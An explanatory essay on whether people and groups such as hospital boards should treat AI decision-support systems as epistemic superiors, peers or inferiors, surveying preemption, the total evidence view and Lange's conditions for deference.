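# Should AI decision-support systems count as superiors, peers or inferiors in collective decisions?

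## What the question asks: advice, rank and disagreement

An AI decision-support system gives a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation to people who make the decision themselves. Hospitals use such systems to read scans and suggest diagnoses, and a committee or an assembly can use one to assess a policy. These people usually have their own view, and when the system's output contradicts it, they have to decide how much weight to give the output against their own judgment. A group has to do this for a single decision that binds all its members.

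Philosophers have mostly treated this as a question of epistemic rank, or rank in matters of knowledge, evidence and justified belief. People may regard the system as their superior and defer to it, as their peer and give its answer the same weight as their own, or as their inferior and set its answer aside when it disagrees. Philosophers developed these ranks for disagreements between people. Hirmiz (2024) applied them to medical AI in *The epistemic role of AI decision support systems* and concluded that none fits.

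Discussions of rank involve two questions, which Elga (2006) separates in *Reflection and Disagreement*. The first is how good an adviser's judgment is, and the second is what you should do with the adviser's opinion once you have answered the first. Elga sets the first aside as "huge, difficult, and domain-specific", since judging a dentist has little in common with judging a weather forecaster. With AI systems both questions are open, and people easily confuse them, for example by assuming that a system's high test score settles what a doctor should do when she disagrees with it.

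### Advising and deciding

An image classifier is a narrow decision-support system that takes one type of input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a label from a short fixed list, often with a probability. Its developers can test it on X-rays whose diagnosis doctors have since confirmed, and count the errors. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is much broader. It takes any text, and often images, and produces text, so a doctor can ask it for a diagnosis and a town council can ask it how a rent cap would affect the supply of housing. Nobody lists the possible answers in advance, and the right answer about the rent cap may not be confirmed for years, if ever. People can therefore rank the classifier by its record on the task at hand, but they often have to rank the language model by its results on other tasks. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that few current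 systems deserve deference and that narrow medical-imaging systems come closest, provided they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians second-guess odd results.

Either program could also decide by itself. If a hospital let the classifier discharge every patient whose film it labelled clear, the same software would no longer be an adviser. United States regulation similarly depends in part on how a program is meant to be used. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition, which the law firm Covington sets out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the program is not intended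 to make her rely primarily on it. A program does not meet this condition simply by being accurate.

Through habit, a system can come to make the decisions even where the rules only let it advise. Hirmiz (2024), in the doctoral dissertation *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, points out that if clinicians defer to a system in every disagreement, the power to decide has passed to the system and it has become a substitute for them. Clinicians who only sign off on the system's advice have therefore not kept the decision.

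### Superior, peer and inferior

Elga defines an adviser's rank by how likely you think the adviser is to be right about a claim, supposing that the two of you disagree about it. You count the adviser as your superior if you think they are more than 50% likely to be right, and as your peer if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken. Elga mentions inferiors without defining them, but by extension an inferior is an adviser you think is less likely than you to be right.

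Suppose you and a friend watch the finish of a horse race. You are confident that Horse A won, and she is equally confident that Horse B did. If you thought beforehand that you were both equally likely to be wrong in such a dispute, she is your peer, and the dispute gives you no reason to stop considering her one. Your estimate of her reliability has to be independent of the disputed reasoning. Otherwise, anyone could conclude that he is the better judge by counting every disagreement with an adviser as the adviser's mistake.

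What you learn about the circumstances may still change the estimate. If you know that your friend cannot think straight in hot weather and the day is hot, you can favour your own answer. Elga treats a dispute over a restaurant bill in the same way. You calculate your share of a modest dinner as $28, and your friend calculates it as $280. You may have considered her your equal at arithmetic, but you would also have said in advance that if one of her answers ever struck you as insane, the mistake would probably be hers. The same rule applies to a doctor who disagrees with a classifier. She can rank it below herself because the film is blurred and the classifier has a poor record on blurred films, but not because it has just missed a tumour, since whether there is a tumour is what they disagree about.

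On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two disagreeing parties is right, so the three ranks cover every possibility. They fit an open-ended diagnosis less well, because both parties may be wrong. If a language model had a 40% chance of being right and the doctor a 20% chance, the model would be the better guide but would not reach the 50% that Elga's definition of a superior requires.

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defines a peer differently. Two people are peers on a question if and only if they meet two conditions:

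- they are equals in their familiarity with the evidence and arguments that bear on it, and
- they are equals in general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

Kelly adds that people have these virtues to different degrees in different domains, and that how close two people must be to count as equals depends on the context, as it does when we call two people the same height.

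Kelly's and Elga's definitions of a peer will usually give the same result for two doctors with the same training and the same file, but often not for a doctor and an AI system. A classifier trained on a million scans that has never received this patient's history is not the doctor's equal in familiarity with the evidence, since it has far more evidence from scans but none from the history. It is also unclear what thoughtfulness would mean for a classifier. Hirmiz relies on Kelly's conditions in denying that AI systems are peers, citing among other things the volume of data available to them and their inability to explain their outputs. Yet the same system could be a peer in Elga's sense if it turned out to be right in half of its yes-or-no disagreements with the doctor. Elga's definition is more useful for deciding what to do in a disagreement, because that decision depends on how likely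 each party is to be right. Kelly's conditions then serve as evidence of that likelihood.

### Rank varies with the person, the question and the time

A system has a rank only in comparison with others. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that board-certified radiologists were right in 83% of 50 difficult imaging cases, trainees in 45%, and the best AI model, GPT-5, in 30%. On 20 November 2025, CRASH Lab, which created the test, published an update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, in which a new model reached 51%. In about two months, the best available system had moved from below the trainees to above them, but it was still far below the radiologists.

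An adviser's rank depends on the question as much as on the date. Elga remarks that one might count the same adviser as a peer in arithmetic and as less than a peer on euthanasia, and AI systems are at least as uneven. In a study that the journal *Science* published on 30 April 2026, an OpenAI model working from emergency patients' records gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model was a preview version of o1, which OpenAI has long since superseded, and it used only written documentation, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* notes. Clinicians at a bedside also use what they see and hear. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* raises this objection to text-only comparisons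 in general, saying that they make doctors compete on the AI's "home turf". The result is still relevant to panels that decide from a written file.

Results on images can look very different. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, mostly from orthopaedics and mostly with X-rays. Clinicians had picked each case because it contained a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a hidden second injury or a history that conflicts with the image. The best two systems passed 8 of the 32 cases, and all seven failed the same 11. These results show where such systems go wrong, but they don't establish that the systems are inferior, because that also depends on how doctors would do on the same cases.

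### Accuracy and being right in a disagreement

The chance that one source is right when two disagree also depends on how much their errors overlap, not only on their overall accuracy. Suppose that a classifier and a doctor read the same 100 films, and that the classifier labels 90 correctly and the doctor 85. If the doctor errs on every film the classifier gets wrong and on five more, they disagree five times and the classifier is right each time. If they never err on the same film, they disagree 25 times and the classifier is right in 15 of those, or 60%. The classifier counts as the doctor's superior in both cases, but when they disagree, she should be nearly certain that it is right in the first case and only mildly inclined to think so in the second.

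Even 60% is an average over many disagreements, so it may not hold for a particular one. Hirmiz gives the example of a chess player reviewing a game he won with a chess engine, a program that finds strong moves. The engine marks several of his moves as blunders, including trading queens. But the player knows from many earlier games that this opponent builds every plan around her queen and plays badly without it. The engine evaluates chess positions far better than he does, but he may still be right about this move against this opponent because he has information the engine lacks. A doctor is in a similar position when she knows something about a patient that the system was never given.

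Ideally, a system's stated confidence would show when it is likely to be wrong. A second version of the radiology test tried to measure this on 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best model on accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro, came close to the radiologists. On a score that deducted points for confident errors but not for "I don't know", the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model scored 758. A board that saw only the accuracy figures would miss the difference that matters most when it judges a single output.

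### Expert and authority, trust and reliance

An expert is someone whose competence in a domain passes a threshold that most of the community does not reach. Authority, by contrast, is relative to a person. Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, on which a source is an epistemic authority for someone if it is in a substantially better position than she is in some domain, if it is therefore able and prepared to help her reach a goal such as knowledge, and if she correctly believes that it meets both conditions. A radiologist is an authority for a family doctor but perhaps not for another radiologist, though she is an expert in either case. An authority must also be substantially better placed than the person, whereas a superior in Elga's sense may be only very slightly better placed.

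Relying on something, such as a thermometer, means acting on the expectation that it will work. Trust in the fuller sense adds an expectation of good will or responsibility, so a failure can be a betrayal. Lange uses a narrower notion, epistemic trust, which depends only on a source's ability to supply reliable information. People can trust a well-tested classifier in this sense without believing that it cares about the patient, and they do not need that belief to treat it as a superior, peer or inferior.

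### A hospital board and a classifier

Suppose a hospital board of three doctors must decide whether a patient has a certain disease. Each doctor is right in 80% of such cases, and the hospital's classifier is right in 90%. For this patient, the classifier returns "yes", but the doctors say no, either unanimously or by two to one.

If the board ranks the classifier as its superior, it changes its verdict to "yes". Philosophers disagree about whether the doctors' own reasons should still count in that case. On the view called preemption, the output replaces them. If the board ranks the classifier as its peer, it gives the output the same weight as its own verdict, so it loses much of its confidence in "no" and might order another test before treating anyone. If it ranks the classifier as its inferior, it keeps its verdict of "no". Hirmiz objects that this last policy would leave a support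 system with practically no value, since the doctors would ignore it whenever they disagreed with it.

The classifier is more accurate than any one of the doctors, 90 to 80, but this does not show that it is superior to the board. The board's verdict combines three judgments, and a combined verdict can be more accurate than any of the judgments that went into it. Whether the board's verdict is more accurate depends on how much the doctors tend to make the same mistakes.

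The decision is collective because the doctors do not all have the same evidence, they combine their views into one diagnosis by some rule, and they share responsibility for that diagnosis. One doctor may have examined the patient this morning while another has only read the file, so the classifier could be superior to the second and inferior to the first on the same question. The rule may be a majority vote, discussion until nobody objects, or a ruling by the chairman after he has heard the others. The rule affects how the classifier's output can enter the decision. It can count as a fourth vote, the doctors can read it before they vote, or only the chairman can see it.

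Studies seldom measure how an AI system ranks against a whole group. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support* concerns the multidisciplinary teams that plan breast cancer treatment, a real counterpart of the board. It found no significant difference on clinical questions between any of several language models, now outdated, and attending physicians, fellows or residents. Such a result compares a model with doctors of a given grade, but it doesn't show how the model compares with the verdict those doctors would reach together, and would have to explain to the patient if it were wrong.

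## AI as a superior: replacing your own judgment or adding to it

A hospital board that ranks its classifier as a superior adopts the classifier's "yes". According to the preemption view, the output then replaces the doctors' own reasons for saying no. Under the rival total evidence view, the doctors keep their reasons and add the output as one more, perhaps a very weighty one. Philosophers developed both views for laypeople who consult human experts and have only recently applied them to machines.

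### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for preemption goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wanted to explain when people should follow a political authority. Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she holds that an authority's belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces your other reasons instead of adding to them. On her view, you should accept someone as an authority when you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what they believe than by working the question out yourself.

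Raz's own example, which Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, examines closely, is a person who must decide whether to sell some shares and has a financial expert's advice. The argument has five steps:

1. The expert makes the right decision more often than you do, and you know nothing else about her that bears on the case.
2. If you always follow her, you will make mistakes exactly as often as she does.
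3. If you give your own judgment some weight, you will sometimes go against her.
4. In those cases you fall back on your own, higher rate of mistakes, so your overall rate ends up somewhere between hers and yours.
5. You therefore do best by letting her judgment replace yours altogether.

Suppose one of the board's doctors is right in 80% of cases and the classifier in 90%. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about 26 cases out of 100, and the classifier will be right in 18 of those. If the doctor always follows the classifier, she will be right 90 times. If she gives her own view enough weight to prevail in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right about 85 times, which is only half the improvement she would get by always following the classifier.

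The result depends on the words "chosen at random". A doctor who could tell which disagreements she was likely to be right about would overrule the classifier only in those, and she could score above 90. Raz rules this out by stipulating that you know nothing about the expert except that she is right more often than you. So his argument supports preemption for people who can't tell which disagreements they are likely to be right about. That describes most patients, but perhaps not a doctor who has examined the patient whose film is being read.

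Keren accepts preemption but thinks that this argument fails to establish it for beliefs. The shareholder has only two options, since putting off the decision amounts to keeping the shares, but someone deciding what to believe can always suspend judgment. If the doctor accepted the classifier's answer only when she agreed with it and otherwise formed no opinion, she would be wrong in 2 cases out of 100 instead of 10. She would also have no opinion in 26 cases, including 18 that the classifier got right, so the policy is attractive only if a false belief is much worse than none. A hospital board can often do something equivalent by ordering another test. In an emergency it may not be able to, and then Raz's reasoning applies more directly. Keren points out, however, that even a two-option case has to meet a condition about how bad the possible mistakes are. The condition is met, for example,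 if both mistakes are equally bad, but this is seldom true of missing a fatal disease and treating a healthy patient.

Keren also denies that being the best available source is enough. He imagines Al, who knows that he would probably get a question wrong and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to. Following Sue is the best Al can do, but that does not justify believing what she says. If someone asked him how he knew, it would not be a good answer to say that his other options were worse. Radiology trainees were in a similar position once a model scored slightly higher than they did on Radiology's Last Exam, since it still got about half of the cases wrong. Zagzebski concedes that her condition needs some qualification for cases like Al's but, according to Keren, she does not supply it.

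### A second argument for preemption

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a more limited form of preemption that does not depend on counting mistakes. Their argument uses the idea of an undercutting defeater, which gives you a reason to stop relying on some evidence without showing that the conclusion is false. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she gets a reason to believe the same and a reason to think the authority has evaluated her evidence better than she has. If so, she should no longer draw conclusions from that evidence directly.

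In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel reconstructs the argument in terms of degrees of confidence. If an authority is 90% confident of a diagnosis and a layperson gives any weight to her own evidence as well, her confidence will move away from 90%. But she has reason to believe that the authority's figure fits the evidence better than hers, so moving away from it would be irrational. Hexsel makes two exceptions. The layperson may still use evidence from outside the authority's domain and any evidence that she has reason to believe the authority ignored.

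This version deals with Keren's third option, since an authority who is unsure can pass on her uncertainty. It applies to a classifier only if its reported probabilities are accurate, so that about nine in ten of its "90%" answers are right. Also, the layperson has reason to think the authority's figure is more accurate than the one she would reach alone, but it doesn't follow that it is more accurate than one she would reach by combining the two. In the earlier example, the doctor and the classifier agree in 74 cases out of 100 and are right in 72 of those, or about 97%. Although the doctor is less accurate than the classifier, her reading adds information as long as she doesn't make the same mistakes, even if both have looked at the same film. When they agree, she should therefore be more confident than the classifier's record alone would justify.

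Hexsel partly avoids this difficulty by defining an authority only in relation to laypeople, whose own readings would carry little or no information. Under that definition, the classifier could be an authority for a patient but not for the doctors on the board, so preemption would not apply to them.

### From human experts to machines

Bjerring and Busch apply these ideas to medicine most directly, using an analogy in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. A general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MR image should adopt the opinion that an expert in such images would form, because the expert knows more, makes fewer mistakes and predicts better. If an AI system outperforms the expert in all these respects, they argue, clinicians likewise have an epistemic obligation to bring their verdicts into line with the system's.

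Bjerring and Busch hold that other considerations could override this obligation. For instance, a doctor may have practical know-how that nobody can encode in a system, or a patient may have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. They also assume that future systems will have more of the relevant information than even expert clinicians. This assumption matters because access to information affected the results of a retinal disease study they cite. A deep-learning system made errors in 5.5% of its referral recommendations, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists, but the gap between the system and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could use the patient histories and notes they normally have. Bjerring and Busch therefore consider whether a junior clinician, who may have less information, is under a stronger obligation than an experienced one.

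They do not conclude that doctors should simply obey. They mainly argue that the obligation would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient decide together from shared information, because the doctor cannot share the grounds of an output she does not understand herself. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the obligation outright, arguing that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise.

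Whether a machine can be an epistemic authority depends on the definition. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people. A condition of that kind would rule out a classifier without beliefs. Jäger's own definition, which Lange adopts, is functional, meaning that it describes what an authority does for someone. The source must be substantially better placed than the person, and able and prepared to help her, but it does not need beliefs. A classifier is better placed than a doctor if its labels match the true diagnoses more often than hers do, and it helps her by returning a label. "Prepared" fits a machine badly, but we can take it to mean that the system is available and suited to the purpose. Jäger is more cautious about non-human authorities.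 He accepts that people speak of theories and instruments as having authority, but suggests that the authority of persons is more fundamental because persons produce these things. On that view, a board that defers to a classifier indirectly defers to its developers and to the doctors who labelled its training films.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald takes a functional approach and speaks of artificial epistemic authorities. Lange follows him, noting that some AI systems already give reliable advice, some are more accurate than human experts in narrow fields, and they find patterns in large datasets that no person could. AI systems are opaque, but laypeople often cannot follow human experts' reasoning either. Lange finds it so plausible that AI systems already serve as authorities that he counts this against any definition that requires an authority to have beliefs. This argument will convince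 only people who share his intuition. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as sources of testimony, argues that revising human-centred concepts to fit AI does little to answer the important questions.

In practice, it matters more whether the system is substantially better placed. Jäger remarks that we would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The classifier's 90% against a single doctor's 80% is probably a substantial difference. But if the three doctors' errors were unrelated, their majority vote would be right in 89.6% of cases. The classifier would then be an authority for each doctor but not for the board.

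Someone can accept artificial authorities without accepting preemption. Jäger lists Hauswald among the philosophers who think preemption is never an appropriate response to an authority, human or otherwise.

The most extreme case is a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human intellectual abilities in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the principle of epistemic deference. Pablo, Leo and MichaelA, in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Principle of epistemic deference*, summarise it as the heuristic that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than those of humans. The case for preemption is strongest here, because such a system would probably have considered any reason that a person could offer. However, the principle concerns the system's beliefs,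 and people would have access only to its statements. They would need some reason to think that those statements expressed its beliefs. McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, similarly observes that Zagzebski's initial defence of authority covers an authority's beliefs and not her testimony.

### Uncritical deference

AI preemptionism is Lange's name for the view that a user should let the output of a recognised artificial authority replace her own reasons for and against a claim. He sees its appeal, since in a narrow field a system does not get tired and developers can improve it faster than a human expert can gain experience. But he argues that three standard objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is a machine.

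A layperson may have a good reason that an authority has overlooked. Jäger tells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the tour by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining why. The story leaves open whether the instructor had thought of Bocheński's reasons. Lange thinks this problem is worse for users of AI systems. Because a system is accurate overall and they cannot follow its reasoning, they may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. They may then defer to it more completely than to a human expert, whose limits are easier to notice.

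Constantin and Grundmann have a good reply. As Hexsel formulates their view, preemption does not cover evidence that you have reason to believe the authority ignored. This exception is easier to apply to a classifier than to a human expert. Bocheński could not check what his instructor had considered, but the board can find out that the classifier received only the film, so the patient's history still counts. Lange describes a mistake that users make about a system, and a hospital could train its staff to avoid it. Still, staff who have learned to set their own reasons aside are probably less likely to ask which of those reasons were missing from the system's input.

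The reply works less well when the layperson's evidence is better than the authority's. Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson who looks up on a clear evening and sees no comet. According to Jäger, they explain that the question no longer falls within the astronomer's domain because the layperson can settle it by a method at least as good as hers. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose her authority over the question if the layperson looked up and saw the comet, which is an odd thing to say about a successful prediction. In the hospital, a biopsy that settles whether the patient has the disease should outweigh the classifier's output, whichever way it turns out. People who weigh all their evidence reach this result without having to say that the question has left the classifier's domain.

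Sometimes an authority gives advice that sounds absurd, as when a doctor who has always been sensible tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Jäger credits Grundmann with showing how laypeople can respond without medical knowledge. They can find out whether other authorities disagree, look for logical mistakes, or check whether the advice has false implications in other fields. *Preemptive Authority* adds that laypeople should not reject a judgment merely because it is outrageous, since some outrageous expert judgments are true. Elga let an absurd restaurant bill count against the friend who calculated it, but that friend was only an equal at arithmetic. Someone who knows far less than the authority has less reason to trust her own sense of what is absurd.

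### Entrenchment

Preemption can also trap people with a bad authority. Jäger describes Jennifer Lackey's examples of people who grow up among terrorists or white supremacists. They choose their authorities by the standards they have learned, sincerely judge them to be reliable, and then replace any doubts with what those authorities believe. Lange fears that AI systems could have the same effect by influencing what people read and believe without anyone noticing. People can judge a human expert by whether she hesitates or contradicts herself, but Lange thinks that AI systems lack such clear signs of failure.

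Preemptionists can reply that a corrupt source is not an authority. On Jäger's definition, an authority must really be in a better position, and a racist leader is not. Zagzebski can add that people's beliefs must survive future as well as present reflection, and that people must change their minds when later evidence goes against them. In another of Lackey's cases, a doctor assures a patient that an abusive examination is standard practice. Lackey argues that the preemption view would require the patient to believe him. Hexsel similarly replies that preemption applies only to what an authority actually believes, and that this patient has plenty of reasons to think the doctor is lying.

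These replies protect the preemption thesis, but they do not help people who are already relying on a bad source, because to them it looks like a good one. The hospital could create the same problem by accident. If the board always adopts the classifier's output, and the hospital measures the classifier's accuracy against the board's final diagnoses, the measured accuracy will be 100%, whatever the real figure. The hospital can avoid this by checking a sample of cases against evidence that does not depend on the classifier, such as biopsies or the patients' later health. It also has to make sure that the output still comes from the model with the good record, because if the vendor has replaced that model, the old results are about a different program.

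### Losing your own grounds

Some critics object that preemption makes people give up good reasons. Jäger calls this "unhinging" a belief from its proper basis. A doctor may have seen for herself that a fever pattern points to an infection, but if she preempts, her belief will rest only on the fact that an authority shares it. Lange thinks this loss is greater with AI. Human experts usually share a framework with the people they advise, so those people can reconstruct some of the reasoning. Many AI systems give no reasons for their output, so the doctor would give up her own grounds without getting any she can understand.

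Katherine Dormandy puts part of the objection in terms of probability. Let *p* be the claim that the patient has the disease, *a* the fact that the authority believes *p*, and *r* a reason of the doctor's own that supports *p*. In Jäger's report, she argues that

Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a*),

provided that *a* and *r* are consistent, logically independent and do not make each other less likely. In words, *p* is more probable given both reasons than given the authority's belief alone. If the classifier returns "yes" and the doctor knows that the patient's mother had the disease, she has more support for the diagnosis than the classifier gives her. Defenders of preemption answer that this may count the same evidence twice. If the doctor's reason is a shadow on the film, and the classifier returned "yes" because of that same shadow, she seems to use it once directly and once through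 the classifier. Jäger doubts that this is double counting, because the fact that an authority finds *r* convincing is different from *r* itself. For the family history, at least, the problem doesn't arise.

Zagzebski stresses that you can still remember and discuss the reasons you have replaced, although your belief no longer rests on them. Critics question whether people can regard a reason as good and yet stop using it. Keren's account suggests a better reply. He thinks that an authority passes on her own good reasons, which then support your belief in place of your weaker ones. If a patient believes a cardiologist, the cardiologist's knowledge of hearts supports the patient's belief, even if the patient could not explain that knowledge.

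It is less clear that this works for a classifier, since nobody can state the grounds for its output, and it may not have grounds in the sense Keren needs. A preemptionist could say that a record of accuracy takes the place of grounds. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, discusses a similar argument by London, who points out that doctors long used aspirin with only a rudimentary knowledge of how it works and still use lithium that way. Funer agrees that demonstrated accuracy is often sufficient. But he argues that a physician has to apply statistical findings to an individual, who may be an outlier, and that her advice is legitimate only if the patient can ask for her reasons. If he is right, a good record may justify the board in believing that the patient has the disease, but the board still needs its doctors' own reasoning to advise the patient about treatment.

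### Adding the output to your own reasons

Lackey, Dormandy and Jäger all prefer some form of the total evidence view, but they differ on when preemption is appropriate, if ever. Jäger classes Lackey with those who reject it in every case. He and Dormandy think it can be appropriate, for example when a person is completely clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable. Lackey does not recommend always adding the authority's view to your own reasons either. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejects both adding and replacing as general policies.

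Preemption looks least plausible when the authority agrees with you. Jäger's earlier article *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) singles out such cases as especially troublesome for what it calls the "Hobbesian approach". If the classifier and all three doctors say yes, and the doctors reached their view without seeing the output, the board should be more confident than it would be with the output alone. A board that dropped its own reasons would still reach the right verdict, but its lower confidence could affect what it does next, for instance if it operates only when at least 95% sure.

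Keren has a separate argument for preemption, based on what it is to trust someone. You do not trust a babysitter if you install cameras throughout the house in case she misbehaves. In the same way, he thinks, you do not trust a speaker if you go on weighing all the other evidence as a precaution. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that you can relax your precautions without abandoning them. Keren also observes that if we tell someone to believe something on another person's authority, we cannot then criticise her for failing to weigh the evidence herself. So a hospital that would blame a doctor for not checking the classifier's output against the film has not asked her to treat the classifier as an authority in his sense.

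### Lange's four conditions on the hospital board

Lange turns the total evidence view into a procedure. If any of four conditions holds, a user should withhold or reconsider deference to an artificial authority. Otherwise, the user should defer. In the hospital case, the classifier has returned "yes" and the board is leaning toward "no".

*Domain mismatch* means that the question lies outside the field for which the system was validated. Suppose the developers tested the classifier only on adults and this patient is nine years old. Its 90% record is then weak evidence about this film, and the doctors are not obliged to change their verdict.

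*Signs of unreliability* are evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. The hospital's records might show that the classifier has often wrongly returned "yes" for patients with scars from old tuberculosis. If this patient has such a scar, the board can keep its "no". As with Elga's ranks, the board cannot count the disputed output itself as another sign of unreliability.

*Conflicting authority* means that a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees. No single doctor on the board is comparably reliable, but an outside specialist with a similar record would be. The board itself might be too, since Jäger allows that a team can be an authority. If the doctors' errors are unrelated, a majority of them is almost exactly as reliable as the classifier, so the condition holds whenever that majority disagrees with it, and the board never has to defer. If the doctors tend to make the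 same mistakes, the majority is hardly better than one doctor and the condition may not hold. The board cannot apply Lange's rule here without knowing how far its members' errors overlap.

*Novel evidence* is an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider. The doctor who saw the patient this morning may have learned about a lung operation that would explain the shadow on the film. Lange suggests that a user can either give the new information to the system and ask again or weigh it against the output herself. If the system is a classifier that accepts only films, she has to weigh it herself. On a board, she also has to tell her colleagues, who otherwise have no reason to depart from the output.

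### Does "otherwise defer" bring preemption back?

Suppose none of the four conditions holds. The patient is an ordinary adult, the classifier has no known weakness with such films, no comparable authority disagrees, and the doctors have no evidence except the film. Under Lange's rule, the board should then adopt "yes", however the doctors themselves read the film. Constantin and Grundmann would recommend the same. Their exception for ignored evidence is close to Lange's fourth condition, and both views limit deference to the authority's domain. Lange's rule is therefore hard to distinguish from a careful form of preemption in the verdict it gives.

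Lange would reply that the output only contributes to the doctors' reasons and that their deference remains open to revision. But if doctors always follow the output when none of the conditions holds, it has the same effect on their verdict as a preemptive reason. Lange's approach still differs from preemption in that doctors can end up more or less confident than the classifier, even when they accept its answer. They also have to keep thinking about the case to notice whether a condition applies, which Lange hopes will help them keep their skills.

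The rule is also incomplete when a condition does hold. The board should then withhold or revisit deference, but the rule doesn't specify how much the output should count after that. For example, the classifier might have lacked information about both a long-forgotten lung operation and a mild headache. The operation could explain away its finding, while the headache probably has no bearing on it. A full total evidence view would give each fact a weight, but Lange's rule leaves that to the user.

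### Can users tell when the conditions hold?

Lange's rule requires people to look for signs of failure, but he argued against AI preemptionism partly because AI systems lack clear ones. This is a real problem, though it is worse for some signs than for others. To check for a domain mismatch, the board needs documents stating which patients and scanners the developers used in testing. To check for conflicting authority, it needs to consult someone else. To check for novel evidence, it needs to know what information the system received. None of these checks requires anyone to understand how the classifier reached its output.

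Recurring errors are harder to find, and an individual doctor may be unable to find them. If she sees 30 relevant cases a year, a classifier that is right 90% of the time will make about three mistakes, and one that is right 80% of the time will make about six. Random variation could easily hide a difference that small. The hospital would have to combine results from many doctors and follow up the patients.

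This monitoring also requires the doctors to keep making their own diagnoses, at least in some cases, before they see the classifier's. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a general tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. A hospital can ease this tension by first using past cases to determine how far to rely on the classifier, then having the board rely on it to that extent for the current patient.

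The conditions are much harder to apply to a general language model. If a town council asks a model how a rent cap would affect housing supply, there may be no validated domain that covers the question, so under the rule the council would never defer to the model. The council will also struggle to tell which evidence is new, since it does not know what the training material contained. It can include its local figures in the question, but it cannot easily tell how much they affected the answer.

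### If few systems qualify

Lange concedes that few current systems meet his requirements for an artificial authority and so deserve deference. At a minimum, the system must stay accurate in its domain, there must be a way to check its reliability continuously, and users must be able to tell that one of the conditions holds. He expects some people to call these requirements unrealistic for commercial products, but thinks they are justified where the stakes are high, as in medical diagnosis, finance and aerospace.

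Only the first of these requirements concerns accuracy. The others depend on what developers and hospitals do, so a new model with a better test score would not automatically meet them. Even Bostrom's superintelligence could fail Lange's test if people had no way to notice when it was wrong.

The concession also makes the rule less useful to people who use AI advice now. The rule covers only when to defer to an artificial authority, and most of them do not have one. A system that falls short of being an authority may still be informative. If the hospital's classifier has been right in 90% of cases but its vendor provides no continuing checks, the board should not treat its output as settling the diagnosis. But the board should not ignore the output either, because a "yes" still makes the disease more likely.

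## AI as a peer: equal weight and the second opinion

A classifier that is not an authority may still be about as good as the people it advises. If the hospital board ranks it as a peer, the doctors have to take its "yes" as seriously as their own "no". What that requires depends on how we resolve an older dispute about what two equally competent people should do when they find they disagree.

### The equal weight view and its critics

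David Christensen, who with Elga is the best-known defender of the equal weight view, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. One becomes confident that each share is $43. Another, who has been just as good at arithmetic in the past, becomes confident that it is $45. Neither answer is absurd, unlike the $280 in Elga's version. On the equal weight view, both friends should lose much of their confidence until someone checks the sum, because each finds her own calculation convincing and neither has any other reason to think her friend made the mistake.

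As in Elga's horse race, people have to judge an AI system's reliability without using the disputed reasoning. This is easier with a classifier than with a colleague, since the hospital can test the classifier on a thousand old films with known diagnoses. It is much harder when the disputed question is connected to many others. Suppose a town councillor opposes a rent cap and a language model recommends one. If she sets aside everything she believes about rents, landlords and markets, she may have nothing left to judge the model by. Elga accepts that this is why people often don't count their opponents in moral and political disputes as peers.

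Kelly objects that the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose two doctors study the same file, which in fact makes a disease 20% likely. One estimates 20% and the other 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. The doctor who read the file correctly then has to give up a correct estimate, and both end up equally reasonable although only one made a mistake. The result is stranger if both misread the file and estimate 70% and 90%, because 80% then becomes the reasonable estimate although the file still supports 20%. Kelly holds that the doctors' confidence should depend on all their evidence, including the file and the two opinions.

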